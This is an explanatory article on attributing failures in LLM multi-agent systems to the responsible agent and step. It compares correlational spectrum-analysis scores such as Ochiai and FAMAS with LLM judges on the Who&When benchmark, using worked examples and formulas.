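# Finding the cause of failures in LLM multi-agent systems: statistical correlation and LLM judges

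## What it means to attribute a multi-agent failure

A large language model (LLM) becomes an agent when software lets it take actions, such as searching the web, opening a file or running a program, and use the results to choose what to do next. In an LLM multi-agent system, several agents work on one task, usually in different roles, and pass their results to one another as text. When the final answer is wrong, developers know the system failed, but not which agent went wrong first. Failure attribution means finding that agent and when it made its mistake, normally from the log of the run.

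### The log, and an example

In most of the systems researchers study, the agents take turns. Microsoft's Magentic-One (Fourney, Bansal et al., 2024) has a lead agent, the Orchestrator, and four specialists: one drives a web browser, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. Before each turn, the Orchestrator checks whether the task is complete and whether the team is repeating itself or making progress. It then picks the next agent and writes an instruction for it. The browsing agent, WebSurfer, turns that instruction into a single action, such as a click or a search, and reports what the page now shows. Each action counts as a step, so logs get long quickly.

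Such a log is a trajectory, an ordered list of steps, each pairing one agent with one action. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), writes it as $\tau = ((i_0,u_0),\dots,(i_H,u_H))$, where $i_t$ is the agent active at step $t$ and $u_t$ is its action. This notation does not suit every system. Anthropic's research feature, which Simon Willison discusses on his weblog, creates agents that search in parallel, so someone would have to put their actions in a single order before identifying "the step" at which the run went wrong.

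*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2025) gives a simple example of misattribution. When a web search fails, existing methods often attribute the failure to the last agent, which reported "no results found", but the actual cause may be an earlier agent's overly restrictive query.

One question in AssistantBench, a collection of realistic web research tasks, is which supermarkets within two blocks of Lincoln Park in Chicago have ready-to-eat salad for under 15 dollars. Suppose a team of four agents works on it and the run goes like this.

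| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting this step alone rescue the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Divides the task: find the shops, then check their prices | There is no mistake to correct |
| 2 | Query writer | Writes a query that demands the user's whole question as an exact phrase | Yes |
| 3 | Searcher | Runs the query as written and gets an empty page | There is no mistake to correct |
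| 4 | Searcher | Reports that it found nothing | Yes, if it should have tried a wider query |
| 5 | Answer writer | States that no supermarket qualifies | Yes, trivially |

Anyone skimming this log would first notice trouble at step 4, where the searcher correctly reports that it found nothing. Step 4 is a symptom, a step that looks wrong because of an earlier error.

### The decisive error

The last column of the table applies a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that set up automated failure attribution as a research problem. Let $Z(\tau)$ be the outcome of a run, with $Z(\tau)=1$ for failure and $Z(\tau)=0$ for success. Now intervene. Take the action of agent $i$ at step $t$, replace it with a correct one, and let the rest of the run unfold from there. Call the resulting trajectory $\tau^{(i,t)}$. An indicator records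 whether the replacement made the difference. It is 1 if the original run failed and the corrected run succeeds, and 0 in every other case:

$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=Z(\tau)\,\bigl[1-Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr].$$

Several steps may pass this test. The decisive error is the earliest of them:

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t .$$

The responsible agent is $i^*$. The project page for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* describes the same idea as "the earliest mistake whose correction would change failure into success".

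In the supermarket run, a broader query at step 2 would have brought up a list of shops, the later agents would have checked the prices, and the answer would have been correct, so $\Delta=1$ for the query writer at step 2. Step 4 arguably passes too, because the searcher could have saved the run by widening the query when it got the empty page. Step 5 certainly passes, because the grader checks only the final answer, and correcting that answer makes the run a success. The same is true of any failed run that ends in an answer, so without the rule that selects the earliest passing step, the last agent would be a suspect in every such run.

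The rule also creates a difficulty at the start of the log. If the replacement could be any action, step 1 would nearly always count as the decisive error, since the planner could have dictated a good query. The requirement that the original action was a mistake prevents this, because the planner's plan was fine. But the formula has no term for that judgement. If the planner had told the query writer to stick closely to the user's wording, reasonable people could disagree about whether the decisive error was at step 1 or step 2. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call step-level annotations "costly and often ambiguous" for a separate reason: finding the decisive step may take a good deal of expertise in the subject of the task.

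The definition also assumes that one correction is enough. In a different failure on the same task, the query might miss one shop and an agent might separately misread the price at another. The answer has to list exactly the right shops, so correcting either mistake alone still leaves a wrong list, and neither mistake meets the definition. *DCFA* (2026) extends the definition to runs that no single correction can fix. In those runs, the decisive error is the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This requires a graded measure of failure instead of a $Z$ that is either 0 or 1. AssistantBench has a score that gives partial credit, but many tasks have no such measure.

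Even the extended version does not cover some failures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three reasons causal attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. In the third case, only the group of agents as a whole can bear the responsibility. Nearly all the experimental work concerns the second case, and its benchmarks assume that each failed run has one right answer.

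### Who&When

Most of that work uses the Who&When benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues released with their definition. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators labeled each log with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The tasks come from AssistantBench and from GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants that require several steps and tools. Each question has a definite answer, so a program can check whether a run failed by comparing the system's answer string with the correct one. For example, one GAIA question is which two US birthplaces of presidents are farthest apart from west to east.

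The logs fall into two very different subsets. In the algorithm-generated subset, a system called CaptainAgent assembled the teams automatically. The hand-crafted subset comes from Magentic-One, whose roles and workflow people designed. Below, the average lengths, numbers of agents and error positions come from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, the ranges of length from Ma and colleagues, and the random baselines from Zhang and colleagues.

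| | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 126 | 58 |
| Steps per log (range) | 5 to 10 | 5 to 130 |
| Steps per log (mean) | 8.7 | 51.6 |
| Steps per log (median) | 10 | 32 |
| Agents per log (mean) | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Position of the decisive step, counting from 0 (mean) | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Random baseline, agent | 29.1% | 12.0% |
| Random baseline, step | 19.1% | 4.2% |

The decisive error tends to come early, as *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) also observes. Subtracting the averages gives about 35 steps after the decisive one in the hand-crafted logs and fewer than five in the algorithm-generated logs. The symptoms appear in these later steps. Magentic-One's recovery routine probably adds more steps, since an Orchestrator that detects a stall reflects, revises the plan and restarts the team.

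The benchmark is so small that one log changes a score by 0.8 percentage points on the algorithm-generated subset and by 1.7 points on the hand-crafted one. A lead of two or three points on the hand-crafted subset therefore amounts to one or two logs. A successor, Who&When Pro, is far larger. *ReCast* (2026) describes it as 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. To label the runs, its makers applied the definition of the decisive step in reverse. They started from a successful run, injected an error at a chosen step, and kept the result only if the run then failed. The decisive step is then known by construction, but the errors are artificial.

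### Scoring an attribution

Two measures recur in almost every experiment, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) writes them out. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of failed runs, with predictions $\hat a$ and $\hat t$ for the agent and step and with labels $a^*$ and $t^*$,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{agent}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\mathbb{I}[\hat a=a^*],\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{step}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\mathbb{I}[\hat t=t^*],$$

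where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Agent-level accuracy is thus the share of runs in which the method names the labelled agent, and step-level accuracy the share in which it names the labelled step. The second is much harder. An agent may act a dozen times in a long log, and a method that blames the right agent for the wrong one of those actions still scores on the first measure. The best figures in the original experiments were 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps.

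Some papers also report step-level accuracy with a tolerance, which counts any prediction within $\delta$ steps of the label as correct. This is reasonable for a developer who will read the neighbouring steps anyway. In short logs, however, the tolerance can hide a meaningful attribution error. With $\delta=2$, a method that picks the searcher's report at step 4 of the supermarket run is scored as correct, although the mistake was the query at step 2.

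Two of the four random baselines in the table look consistent with uniform guessing, but the other two do not. A guesser that picks uniformly among $n$ steps is right with probability $1/n$. The algorithm-generated logs have 5 to 10 steps, with a mean of 8.7, so the average of $1/n$ cannot exceed about 13%, but the published step-level baseline is 19.1%. The agent-level baseline for the hand-crafted logs is too low. These logs have 5.7 agents on average, so a uniform guess among them should succeed at least 17.5% of the time, not 12.0%. Perhaps the guesser drew from a longer list of names than the agents that took part. These discrepancies matter mainly for claims that a method does worse than chance. For example, a step-level score of 15% on the algorithm-generated subset is below the published baseline but above what uniform guessing would achieve.

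### Two families of method

Directly testing which step meets the definition would mean correcting each suspect step and rerunning the system, which costs money and does not always give the same result. Most methods therefore try to identify the same step from cheaper evidence, and they fall into two families according to the kind of evidence they use.

A correlational method computes a statistic that ranks agents or steps by how strongly they correlate with failure or abnormal behaviour. One version, spectrum analysis, runs the same task many times and ranks actions by how much more often they occur in failed runs than in successful ones. Other versions need only one failed run, which they compare with stored earlier runs to find steps that look unusual. For the supermarket task, the method would score each of the five steps and name the one with the highest score.

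To use an LLM judge, someone gives a language model the log and the task and asks it to name the responsible agent and step. The judge may reason about what would have happened had the query been broader, but it does so by reading the log. According to *Who Broke the System?* (2026), the judge "approximates this criterion by reasoning over the logged trajectory and the query".

The families differ in the kind of evidence they use, and both can involve a language model. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues pass each step of a log through a language model and compute a score from the model's internal activity. Their method is correlational because it doesn't ask the model who is at fault. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the families by using an anomaly score to shorten the log and then giving what remains to a judge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues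 use both because execution statistics may miss a failure of meaning, such as an invented fact, while a judge tends to lose accuracy when it has to read a long log.

The literature does not use these terms consistently. Ma and colleagues say that current diagnostic tools "rely on statistical correlations", and cite the low scores of LLM judges on Who&When as support. Qi and colleagues group prompted judges with spectrum analysis as "data-driven" methods, separate from causal inference. The broad usage is defensible because neither judges nor spectrum analysis changes a step to see what happens. But a judge computes no correlation, and the two methods can pick the same wrong step for different reasons. If a judge wrongly blames the searcher at step 4, it may have misread the log. A statistical method can pick step 4 even when its calculation is correct, because reports of empty searches are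 correlated with failure. Using "correlational" only for methods that compute a statistic makes this difference clear.

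## Why correlation with failure tends to pick out symptoms

Suppose a team of agents answers questions from a long online table. A downloader agent saves the table, an analyst agent looks up the relevant entry, and a writer agent gives the answer. Sometimes the downloader saves only the first page. This is the upstream error, U. If the entry is on a later page, the analyst reports that the table has no such entry. This report is the symptom, S, and the run usually ends in failure, F. A truncated table does no harm when the entry is on the first page, so U affects F only through S.

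The counts below are hypothetical. They cover 100 runs, of which 35 fail.

| Table truncated (U) | Analyst reports no entry (S) | Runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 24 | 23 |
| Yes | No | 6 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| No | No | 60 | 3 |

U occurred in 30 runs, 23 of which failed. S occurred in 34 runs, 32 of which failed. S matches failure more closely for two reasons. In six runs, U did no harm because the entry was on the first page. In ten runs without U, the analyst had the whole table but still missed the entry, for example by misspelling a name, and nine of those runs failed.

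### How the symptom outscores the cause

The Ochiai score is a common formula in spectrum analysis, and Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, list it among the standard ones for locating software faults. For an event $X$ it is

$$O(X)=\frac{n_{XF}}{\sqrt{n_X\,n_F}},$$

where $n_{XF}$ is the number of failed runs that contain $X$, $n_X$ the number of all runs that contain it, and $n_F$ the number of failed runs. The score reaches 1 when $X$ occurs in every failed run and in no others. Its square is the share of $X$'s runs that failed, multiplied by the share of failures that contain $X$. In the example,

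$$O(U)=\frac{23}{\sqrt{30\times 35}}\approx 0.71,\qquad O(S)=\frac{32}{\sqrt{34\times 35}}\approx 0.93.$$

A method that ranks events by this score would point to the analyst. The calculation is correct, because S is the better predictor of failure.

The general reason is a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. The mutual information $I(X;F)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $F$. If U affects F only through S, and nothing else links the two, then anyone who already knows S learns nothing more about F from U, so $I(U;F\mid S)=0$. The information that U and S jointly carry about F can be split in two ways:

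$$I(S;F)+I(U;F\mid S)=I(U;F)+I(S;F\mid U).$$

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(S;F)\ge I(U;F)$. In the example, U carries about 0.24 bits about failure and S about 0.65, out of a possible 0.93. (The counts fit the assumption only approximately, since runs come in whole numbers.)

Along a chain of yes-or-no events like this one, the ordinary correlation coefficients multiply. The correlation is 0.64 between U and S and 0.89 between S and F, which gives about 0.57 between U and F. Each further link weakens the association, and five links of 0.89 each would leave 0.56. In long logs, such as the hand-crafted ones in Who&When, dozens of steps may follow the decisive error, so its correlation with failure may be weak.

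The inequality does not always hold for Ochiai scores, because they also increase with how often an event occurs. Suppose U occurs in 90 of 100 runs, S occurs in ten of those 90, and S raises the failure rate only from 50% to 60%. U then scores 0.68 and S scores 0.27. U scores higher here because it occurs in most runs, and a harmless step that occurred in 90 runs would score about the same.

The seven successful runs that contain U also lower its score. Software engineers call this coincidental correctness, which is when a program executes the faulty code and still passes the test. Bandyopadhyay (2013) notes in *Mitigating the Effect of Coincidental Correctness in Spectrum Based Fault Localization* that such tests make Ochiai and similar formulas less effective. In the table, deleting those seven runs would raise U's score only to 0.81, still below S's.

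A developer who trusts the ranking would repair S, but that alone can remove at most nine failures, the ones in which the analyst had the whole table. It can't prevent the 23 failures that contain both events, because there the analyst's report is accurate. The entry isn't in the file it received, so even a perfect analyst wouldn't find it. If the developer repairs the downloader instead, the 30 runs with a truncated table should fail about as often as the other 70 did, which is 17% of the time. That would mean about five failures in those runs instead of 23, or 18 fewer.

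Giving the analyst the missing entry at S could also make a run succeed, but it supplies what the downloader should have provided. Even if this counts as a correction, the truncated download is still the decisive error because it comes earlier.

### When the cause scores higher

Now change the example so that the truncated table causes trouble in different ways. In some runs the analyst reports no entry. In others it takes a similar entry from the first page, or adds up a column and gets too small a total, or writes a script that crashes. U occurs in 30 runs and causes all 24 failures, six through each of these four symptoms. No symptom appears in a successful run. Then

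$$O(U)=\frac{24}{\sqrt{30\times 24}}\approx 0.89,\qquad O(S_k)=\frac{6}{\sqrt{6\times 24}}=0.50$$

for each symptom $S_k$. The cause now ranks first by a wide margin, although six of its runs succeeded and every run with a symptom failed.

Correlation finds the cause when the cause recurs and its consequences vary. If U lies behind every failure and leads to $k$ equally common symptoms that never occur in successful runs, each symptom scores $\sqrt{1/k}$ and U scores $\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the share of runs containing U that fail. As a rough threshold, U scores higher than the symptoms when $p$ is greater than $1/k$. With four symptoms, this means more than a quarter of the runs containing U must fail.

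The data-processing inequality still holds in this case, so the four symptoms *together* carry at least as much information about failure as U does, but the method scores them one at a time. If someone merged them into a single event, "the analyst's output is wrong", that event would occur in all 24 failed runs and no others, so it would score 1.0 and overtake U. The ranking therefore depends partly on how finely the method divides the log into events. In ordinary programs, numbered lines of code mostly settle this in advance, but agents write free text, so someone has to decide when two steps count as the same event.

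The reverse pattern is just as easy to construct. If four different upstream errors each occur in six failed runs and no successful ones, and all produce the same symptom, each error scores 0.50 while the symptom scores 1.0. This pattern seems likely when runs come from many different tasks, because a badly worded query is specific to its task, while a symptom such as "no results found" looks much the same everywhere. Repeating one task is more promising, and Ge and colleagues base their method on the observation that the responsible action often recurs when the same task runs again.

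### Confounding, and runs that all fail

In the chain, S at least contributes to the failure. Correlation can also pick out a step that doesn't contribute to the failure, if a third factor, called a confounder, makes both more likely. For LLM agents, task difficulty is an obvious candidate. Ma and colleagues list it alongside the agents' settings, such as temperature and time limits, and unrecorded factors, such as the fluctuating performance of an outside service.

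In a hypothetical example, a system fails 10% of 50 easy tasks and 60% of 50 hard ones. The planner revises its plan in 10 of the easy runs and 40 of the hard ones, and revising has no effect on the outcome.

| Tasks | Failed runs, plan revised | Failed runs, plan not revised |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 10 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard | 24 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
| All | 25 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

Overall, half the runs with a revised plan fail, compared with a fifth of the others. Revising the plan therefore gets an Ochiai score of 0.60, even though it has no effect on failure. The association disappears when easy and hard tasks are analyzed separately. Repeating a single task also removes it, because the difficulty is constant, but doesn't control for conditions that change between runs, such as a website that is slow one afternoon and fast the next.

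Even after correcting for confounders, the symptom in a causal chain can still rank first. The average causal effect of an event is how much the failure rate would change if the event happened in every run instead of in none. Estimated from the table of 100 runs, this effect is about 88 percentage points for the symptom S, with U held fixed, and about 60 for U.

The estimate for S also relies on a comparison that makes little sense. It uses the six runs in which the table was truncated but the analyst found the entry to predict what would happen if the analyst found it in the other 24. In the six runs, the entry was on the first page. In the other 24 it was not, and no change to the analyst could put it there. The estimate is therefore of little use for those 24 runs, because a developer could not prevent S in them without undoing U.

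A simpler problem is that every run may fail, as can easily happen on a hard task. No event can then be correlated with failure, because the outcome never varies. Ochiai still produces a score, but it depends only on how many of the runs contain a step. After 20 failed runs and no successes, every step that appears in all of them scores 1.0, including the opening plan and the final answer if they always appear. Having too few failures is also a problem. *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, 2021) points out that statistical methods for locating software faults generally need many failures as well as many successes. Who&When contains only failed runs, so a method that needs successes must get them by running the systems again.

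### Precedents in ordinary software

Software engineers met these problems long before LLM agents existed. *Causal inference for statistical fault localization* (Baah, Podgurski and Harrold, 2010) treats the search for a faulty statement as an observational study, like a medical study in which the researcher cannot assign the treatment. Here the treatment is whether a test run executes the statement, and the outcome is whether the test fails. Whether a statement runs depends on earlier conditions in the program, so a correct statement may look faulty because a faulty condition controls when it runs.

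Their remedy uses the program dependence graph, a map of which statements control or feed others, to find out what to adjust for. In the version that Küçük and colleagues describe, the model is a linear regression, which one can write as

$$Y=\alpha+\tau T+\beta C+\varepsilon .$$

$Y$ is 1 if the test fails, $T$ is 1 if the run executes the statement under suspicion, and $C$ is 1 if it executes the condition that controls that statement. The coefficient $\tau$ is the suspicion score. It compares runs that reached the same condition, so it doesn't include the effect of reaching that condition. Baah and colleagues reported that the model significantly improved fault localization. Baah's 2012 dissertation, *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization*, analysed the existing formulas and concluded that they find the parts of a program most associated with failure, not the causes.

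Küçük and colleagues describe a bug in Google's Closure Compiler, where a programmer had written "less than" instead of "less than or equal to" in one condition. Two of 6,050 tests failed. Ochiai gave the faulty condition the same score as 23 other items and an average rank of 17th. Küçük and colleagues' proposed method, UniVal, predicts how each test would have ended if a variable had taken a different value, adjusting for the values that fed into that variable. It ranked the faulty condition fifth overall and first among the conditions.

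They then stopped adjusting for the faulty condition when scoring a correct one nearby. The correct condition's score rose from 0.001 to 0.01, and its rank from 18th to 14th, as expected from confounding. The correct condition also overtook the faulty one, but only because the faulty one's score fell from 0.086 to 0.005. That fall is puzzling, since UniVal fits a separate model for each variable and the change affected only the correct condition's model. The case shows that adjustment matters, though perhaps less than the swap in ranks suggests.

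The larger experiment is more convincing. It covered 17 Java programs and about 800 versions with real faults, and compared UniVal with seven other techniques by the share of the code a developer would have to inspect before reaching the fault. UniVal did worse than a competitor in only seven of 119 comparisons. A modified form of the 2010 regression almost always came second, so the two leading methods both adjusted for confounding. Podgurski is an author of both. The adjustment did not take long either. UniVal averaged 56 seconds and the regression 45, against about four for the simple formulas. Predicate switching, which reruns the program with conditions forced to come out the other way, took 660 seconds. A causal method also did better in *Causal Program Dependence Analysis* (2021), where it placed 166% more faulty elements at the top of the ranking than spectrum analysis did on the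 Siemens suite, a standard set of test programs.

These results concern faulty code, which stays in one place, runs many times, and has dependencies that a tool can read from the source code. An agent's mistake may occur only once, in a sentence it writes. Software that fails intermittently on the same input is a closer parallel, because LLM agents also tend to fail this way.

In *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, Fariha, Nath and Meliou (2020) studied six applications of this kind. For two of them, the database driver Npgsql and an application built on the message queue Kafka, they report collecting 50 successful and 50 failed runs each. They recorded events such as "this method returns the wrong value" or "these two threads access the same object at once", and kept only those that occurred in every failed run and no successful one. These events therefore all have an Ochiai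 score of 1.0, and no formula based on the same counts could rank one above another.

The statistics cannot separate causes from symptoms, so their method, AID, then tests the events by experiment. It first orders the events in time, since an event can only cause something that comes later. It then forces a group of early events back to how they were in the successful runs, for example by adding a delay or a lock, and runs the program again. If the failure disappears, the group contains a cause, and AID divides it further. If the failure persists, AID discards the group. It can also rule out some later events without changing them, such as one that still occurs when the failure does not.

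| Application | Events perfectly correlated with failure | Events on the causal path | Interventions, AID | Interventions, ordinary group testing (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Npgsql | 14 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Kafka application | 72 | 5 | 17 | 33 |
| Azure Cosmos DB application | 64 | 7 | 15 | 42 |
| Microsoft: Network | 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Microsoft: BuildAndTest | 25 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Microsoft: HealthTelemetry | 93 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

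The columns add up to 292 events that correlate perfectly with failure, 29 of which lie on a causal path. Most of those 29 are also symptoms, because a causal path includes the root cause and everything it sets off on the way to the failure. In Npgsql, two threads compete for an index variable, one of them reads past the end of an array, and the resulting exception crashes the application. Only the race between the threads is the root cause. With one root cause per application, six of the 292 events are root causes. Fariha and colleagues report that in every case the cause AID found matched the developers' explanation or the developers confirmed it.

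When the intermediate symptoms of a root cause vary between failed runs, the method removes them but keeps a later symptom that all the failures share. Suppose a root cause C sometimes leads to failure through A₁ and then B, and sometimes through A₂ and then B. Neither A₁ nor A₂ occurs in every failed run, so the first, purely statistical stage removes both. B does occur in every failed run, so it stays in, tied with C.

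AID assumes that each failure has a single root cause and that some recorded event captures it or comes close. It also needs events that occur in every failed run and in no successful one. Such events may be rare with LLM agents, because an agent can make the same mistake in two runs and recover in only one of them.

### The claim as made for LLM agents

In work on LLM agents, Ma and colleagues write that diagnostic methods based on statistical correlation often mistake downstream symptoms for root causes. They cite three papers in support: CF-GODE, a method for causal inference in multi-agent dynamical systems; a paper by Epperson and colleagues on interactive debugging and steering of multi-agent AI systems; and CodeJudgeBench, a benchmark of LLM judges on coding tasks. Judging by their subjects, none of the three tests whether statistical attribution favours symptoms in agent logs.

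The experiment by Ma and colleagues also doesn't test whether correlation with failure tends to pick out symptoms. They compare their method, which infers a causal graph from the log, with four baselines on Who&When. One baseline picks an agent or step at random. The other three are GPT-4o judges: one reads the whole log at once, another goes through it step by step, and the third repeatedly halves the log to narrow down the location. The paper calls the first of these judges "a global correlation-based method", but the comparison includes no spectrum formula or anomaly score.

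Ma and colleagues add that, on inspection, the baselines often blamed a downstream symptom. They give no count, and the only baselines that read the log were judges, so the observation is about how language models read logs. In their survey, Qi and colleagues make the related point that one invented fact or misrouted message can set off a cascade that hides the original error. This explains why attribution is hard for any method, and for human readers too.

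The claim that correlation tends to pick out symptoms rests mainly on the mathematics of the chain and on experience with ordinary software. Both are good reasons to expect this bias, but neither shows how large it is for LLM agents, and the example with four symptoms shows that it can reverse. A direct test would apply a spectrum formula to runs whose decisive step is known, and count how many of its wrong answers fall before that step and how many after. The count would have to account for the decisive step's position, because when that step comes early, as it usually does in Who&When, even random guesses mostly land after it.

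## Comparing repeated runs of the same task

One GAIA question asks for the volume of a fish bag, as calculated in a University of Leicester paper titled "Can Hiccup Supply Enough Fish to Maintain a Dragon's Diet?" In one failed run by Magentic-One, a badly worded web search at step 3 returned the wrong results. At step 11, an agent tried to read a file and got a "file not found" message. The team then revised its plan and searched again at step 21, but the query was still poor and the run never recovered. An LLM judge that read this log blamed the failure on step 11.

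Ge and colleagues show four more runs of the same task. The two that failed contain the same kind of poor search. In the two that succeeded, the system searched differently. None of the four involved the file-reading agent. Anyone comparing the five runs would suspect the search.

FAMAS, which Ge and colleagues built on this idea, was the first method to apply spectrum analysis to LLM multi-agent systems. It depends on the cause recurring from run to run, as described in the previous section.

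### From logs to counts

FAMAS takes one failed run and repeats the task 20 times from the beginning, which gives 21 logs. Some of the new runs may succeed.

The logs are free text, so an LLM (Qwen2.5-72B) first converts each one into a sequence of triples. A triple records which agent acted, what it did and what state resulted, for example "WebSurfer, web search, page of irrelevant results". The LLM works through the log in chunks because it extracts details less reliably from long inputs. Logs from different runs rarely describe the same event in the same words, so a second stage sorts the triples by agent, and the LLM clusters those that mean the same thing. Each cluster counts as one triple.

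The state is an important part of the triple because agents often do nominally the same thing in passing and failing runs, such as searching the web, and only the results differ. Spectrum methods assume that a failing run executes the program differently from the passing runs, as *SemLoc* (2026) points out in a discussion of ordinary software. Recording the state lets FAMAS tell a search that worked from one that didn't. But it also means that each triple partly describes a consequence, and consequences tend to correlate with failure more strongly than causes do.

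The results depend heavily on how the LLM clusters the triples. If it groups good searches with bad ones, the contrast between failed and successful runs disappears. Splitting them too finely leaves every triple occurring only once, so the counts can't show which triples are linked to failure. Ge and colleagues don't report how often the LLM groups triples correctly.

FAMAS then builds two matrices with one row per run and one column per triple. The coverage matrix contains 1 if the triple occurs in the run and 0 if it doesn't, and the frequency matrix contains the number of occurrences. A second pair of matrices records the same information for agents, and a vector records which runs succeeded.

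### The score

The starting point is a standard formula called Kulczynski2. In the notation of the Ochiai score,

$$K(X)=\frac12\left(\frac{n_{XF}}{n_F}+\frac{n_{XF}}{n_X}\right).$$

The first fraction is the share of failed runs that contain $X$, and the second is the share of runs containing $X$ that failed. Kulczynski2 is the arithmetic mean of these two shares, and Ochiai is their geometric mean.

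FAMAS changes this formula in several ways. The first change is a decay for repetition. A run in which $X$ occurs $f$ times adds $\lambda^{f-1}$ to the count instead of 1, with $\lambda=0.9$, so a run with two occurrences adds 0.9. This is meant to reduce the weight of actions that agents repeat all the time. Write $K_\lambda$ for the formula with these decayed counts. The full score is

$$S(X)=\alpha\,K_\lambda(X)\,(1+\beta)(1+\gamma),\qquad \alpha=1+\log_{1/\lambda} f_0 ,$$

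where $f_0$ is the number of times $X$ occurs in the original failed run. The factor $\alpha$ therefore rewards repetition within that run. The other two terms compare $X$ with the rest of what its agent does. $\beta$ is $X$'s share of all the agent's actions across the runs, and $\gamma$ is the share of the runs featuring that agent in which $X$ occurs. Without them, Ge and colleagues argue, busy agents would dominate the ranking and an agent that appears only once would escape notice.

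Here is a small example modelled on the dragon question, with three failed runs and two successful ones. The counts are hypothetical.

| Triple | Original run (failed) | Failed re-runs | Successful re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator makes a plan | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| WebSurfer searches with a poor query | 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| WebSurfer searches with a good query | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| FileSurfer finds no file | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
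| Orchestrator gives a wrong answer | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Orchestrator gives the right answer | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The poor search occurs in every failed run and in no successful one, so $K_\lambda=1$, with or without the decay. It occurs twice in the original run, so $\alpha=1+\log_{1/0.9}2\approx 7.58$. It accounts for four of WebSurfer's six actions, so $\beta\approx 0.67$, and it occurs in three of the five runs that feature WebSurfer, so $\gamma=0.6$. The score is

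$$S=7.58\times 1\times 1.67\times 1.6\approx 20.2 .$$

The same calculation for the other triples in the original run, with simpler scores for comparison, gives the following.

| Triple | Kulczynski2 | FAMAS without $\alpha$ | FAMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | 1.00 | 2.67 | 20.2 |
| Plan | 0.80 | 2.46 | 18.6 |
| No file found | 0.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Wrong answer | 1.00 | 2.04 | 2.04 |

Kulczynski2 alone doesn't distinguish the poor search from the wrong answer, which is only a symptom. Without $\alpha$, the poor search ranks above the wrong answer but ties with the missing file, because FileSurfer did nothing else and so gets the highest possible $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The full score ranks the poor search first.

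The poor search ranks first mainly because the team repeated it. With $\lambda=0.9$, a second occurrence in the failed run multiplies the score by more than seven, while the other factors together can never exceed 4. If the team had searched only once in the original run, the plan would have ranked first by a wide margin, since it occurs twice. The search's actual lead over the plan is very small. If WebSurfer had also opened three web pages during these runs, $\beta$ for the poor search would drop to 0.44 and the plan would rank first, although opening pages is unrelated to the error.

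### Results on Who&When

Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on all 184 logs. They report agent-level accuracy and what they call action-level accuracy, which is the share of runs in which the triple containing the labelled step ranks first. A tie for first place counts as a miss. The judges in the table are the whole-log and step-by-step GPT-4o judges from the previous section, here given the reference answer.

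| Method | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: action | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: action | All: agent | All: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Judge, whole log | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% | 54.6% | 10.2% |
| Judge, step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 35.0% | 19.7% |
| Tarantula | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 6.9% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
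| Jaccard | 50.8% | 19.8% | 58.6% | 22.4% | 53.3% | 20.7% |
| Dstar2 | 50.0% | 19.0% | 60.3% | 24.1% | 53.3% | 20.7% |
| Kulczynski2 | 50.8% | 19.8% | 62.1% | 24.1% | 54.3% | 21.2% |
| Ochiai | 50.8% | 19.8% | 62.1% | 25.9% | 54.3% | 21.7% |
| FAMAS | 55.6% | 23.8% | 62.1% | 41.4% | 57.6% | 29.3% |

FAMAS has the highest overall accuracy at both levels, but nearly all of its action-level lead comes from the hand-crafted logs, where it finds the labelled action in 24 of 58 cases. On the algorithm-generated logs, it finds the labelled action in 30 of 126 cases, slightly fewer than the step-by-step judge and not far above the published random baseline.

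Four of the five standard formulas do about equally well, but Tarantula does much worse. It divides the share of failed runs that contain $X$ by the sum of that share and the share of successful runs that contain $X$. Ge and colleagues attribute its poor results to tasks on which no run succeeded, since the second share is then undefined. That is probably part of the reason, but Tarantula also gives the maximum score of 1.0 to every triple that never occurs in a successful run, even one that occurs in a single failed run. In the dragon example, the poor search, the missing file and the wrong answer would all tie at 1.0, and the scoring rule counts a tie as a miss. Such ties must be common in free-text logs, where many triples are rare.

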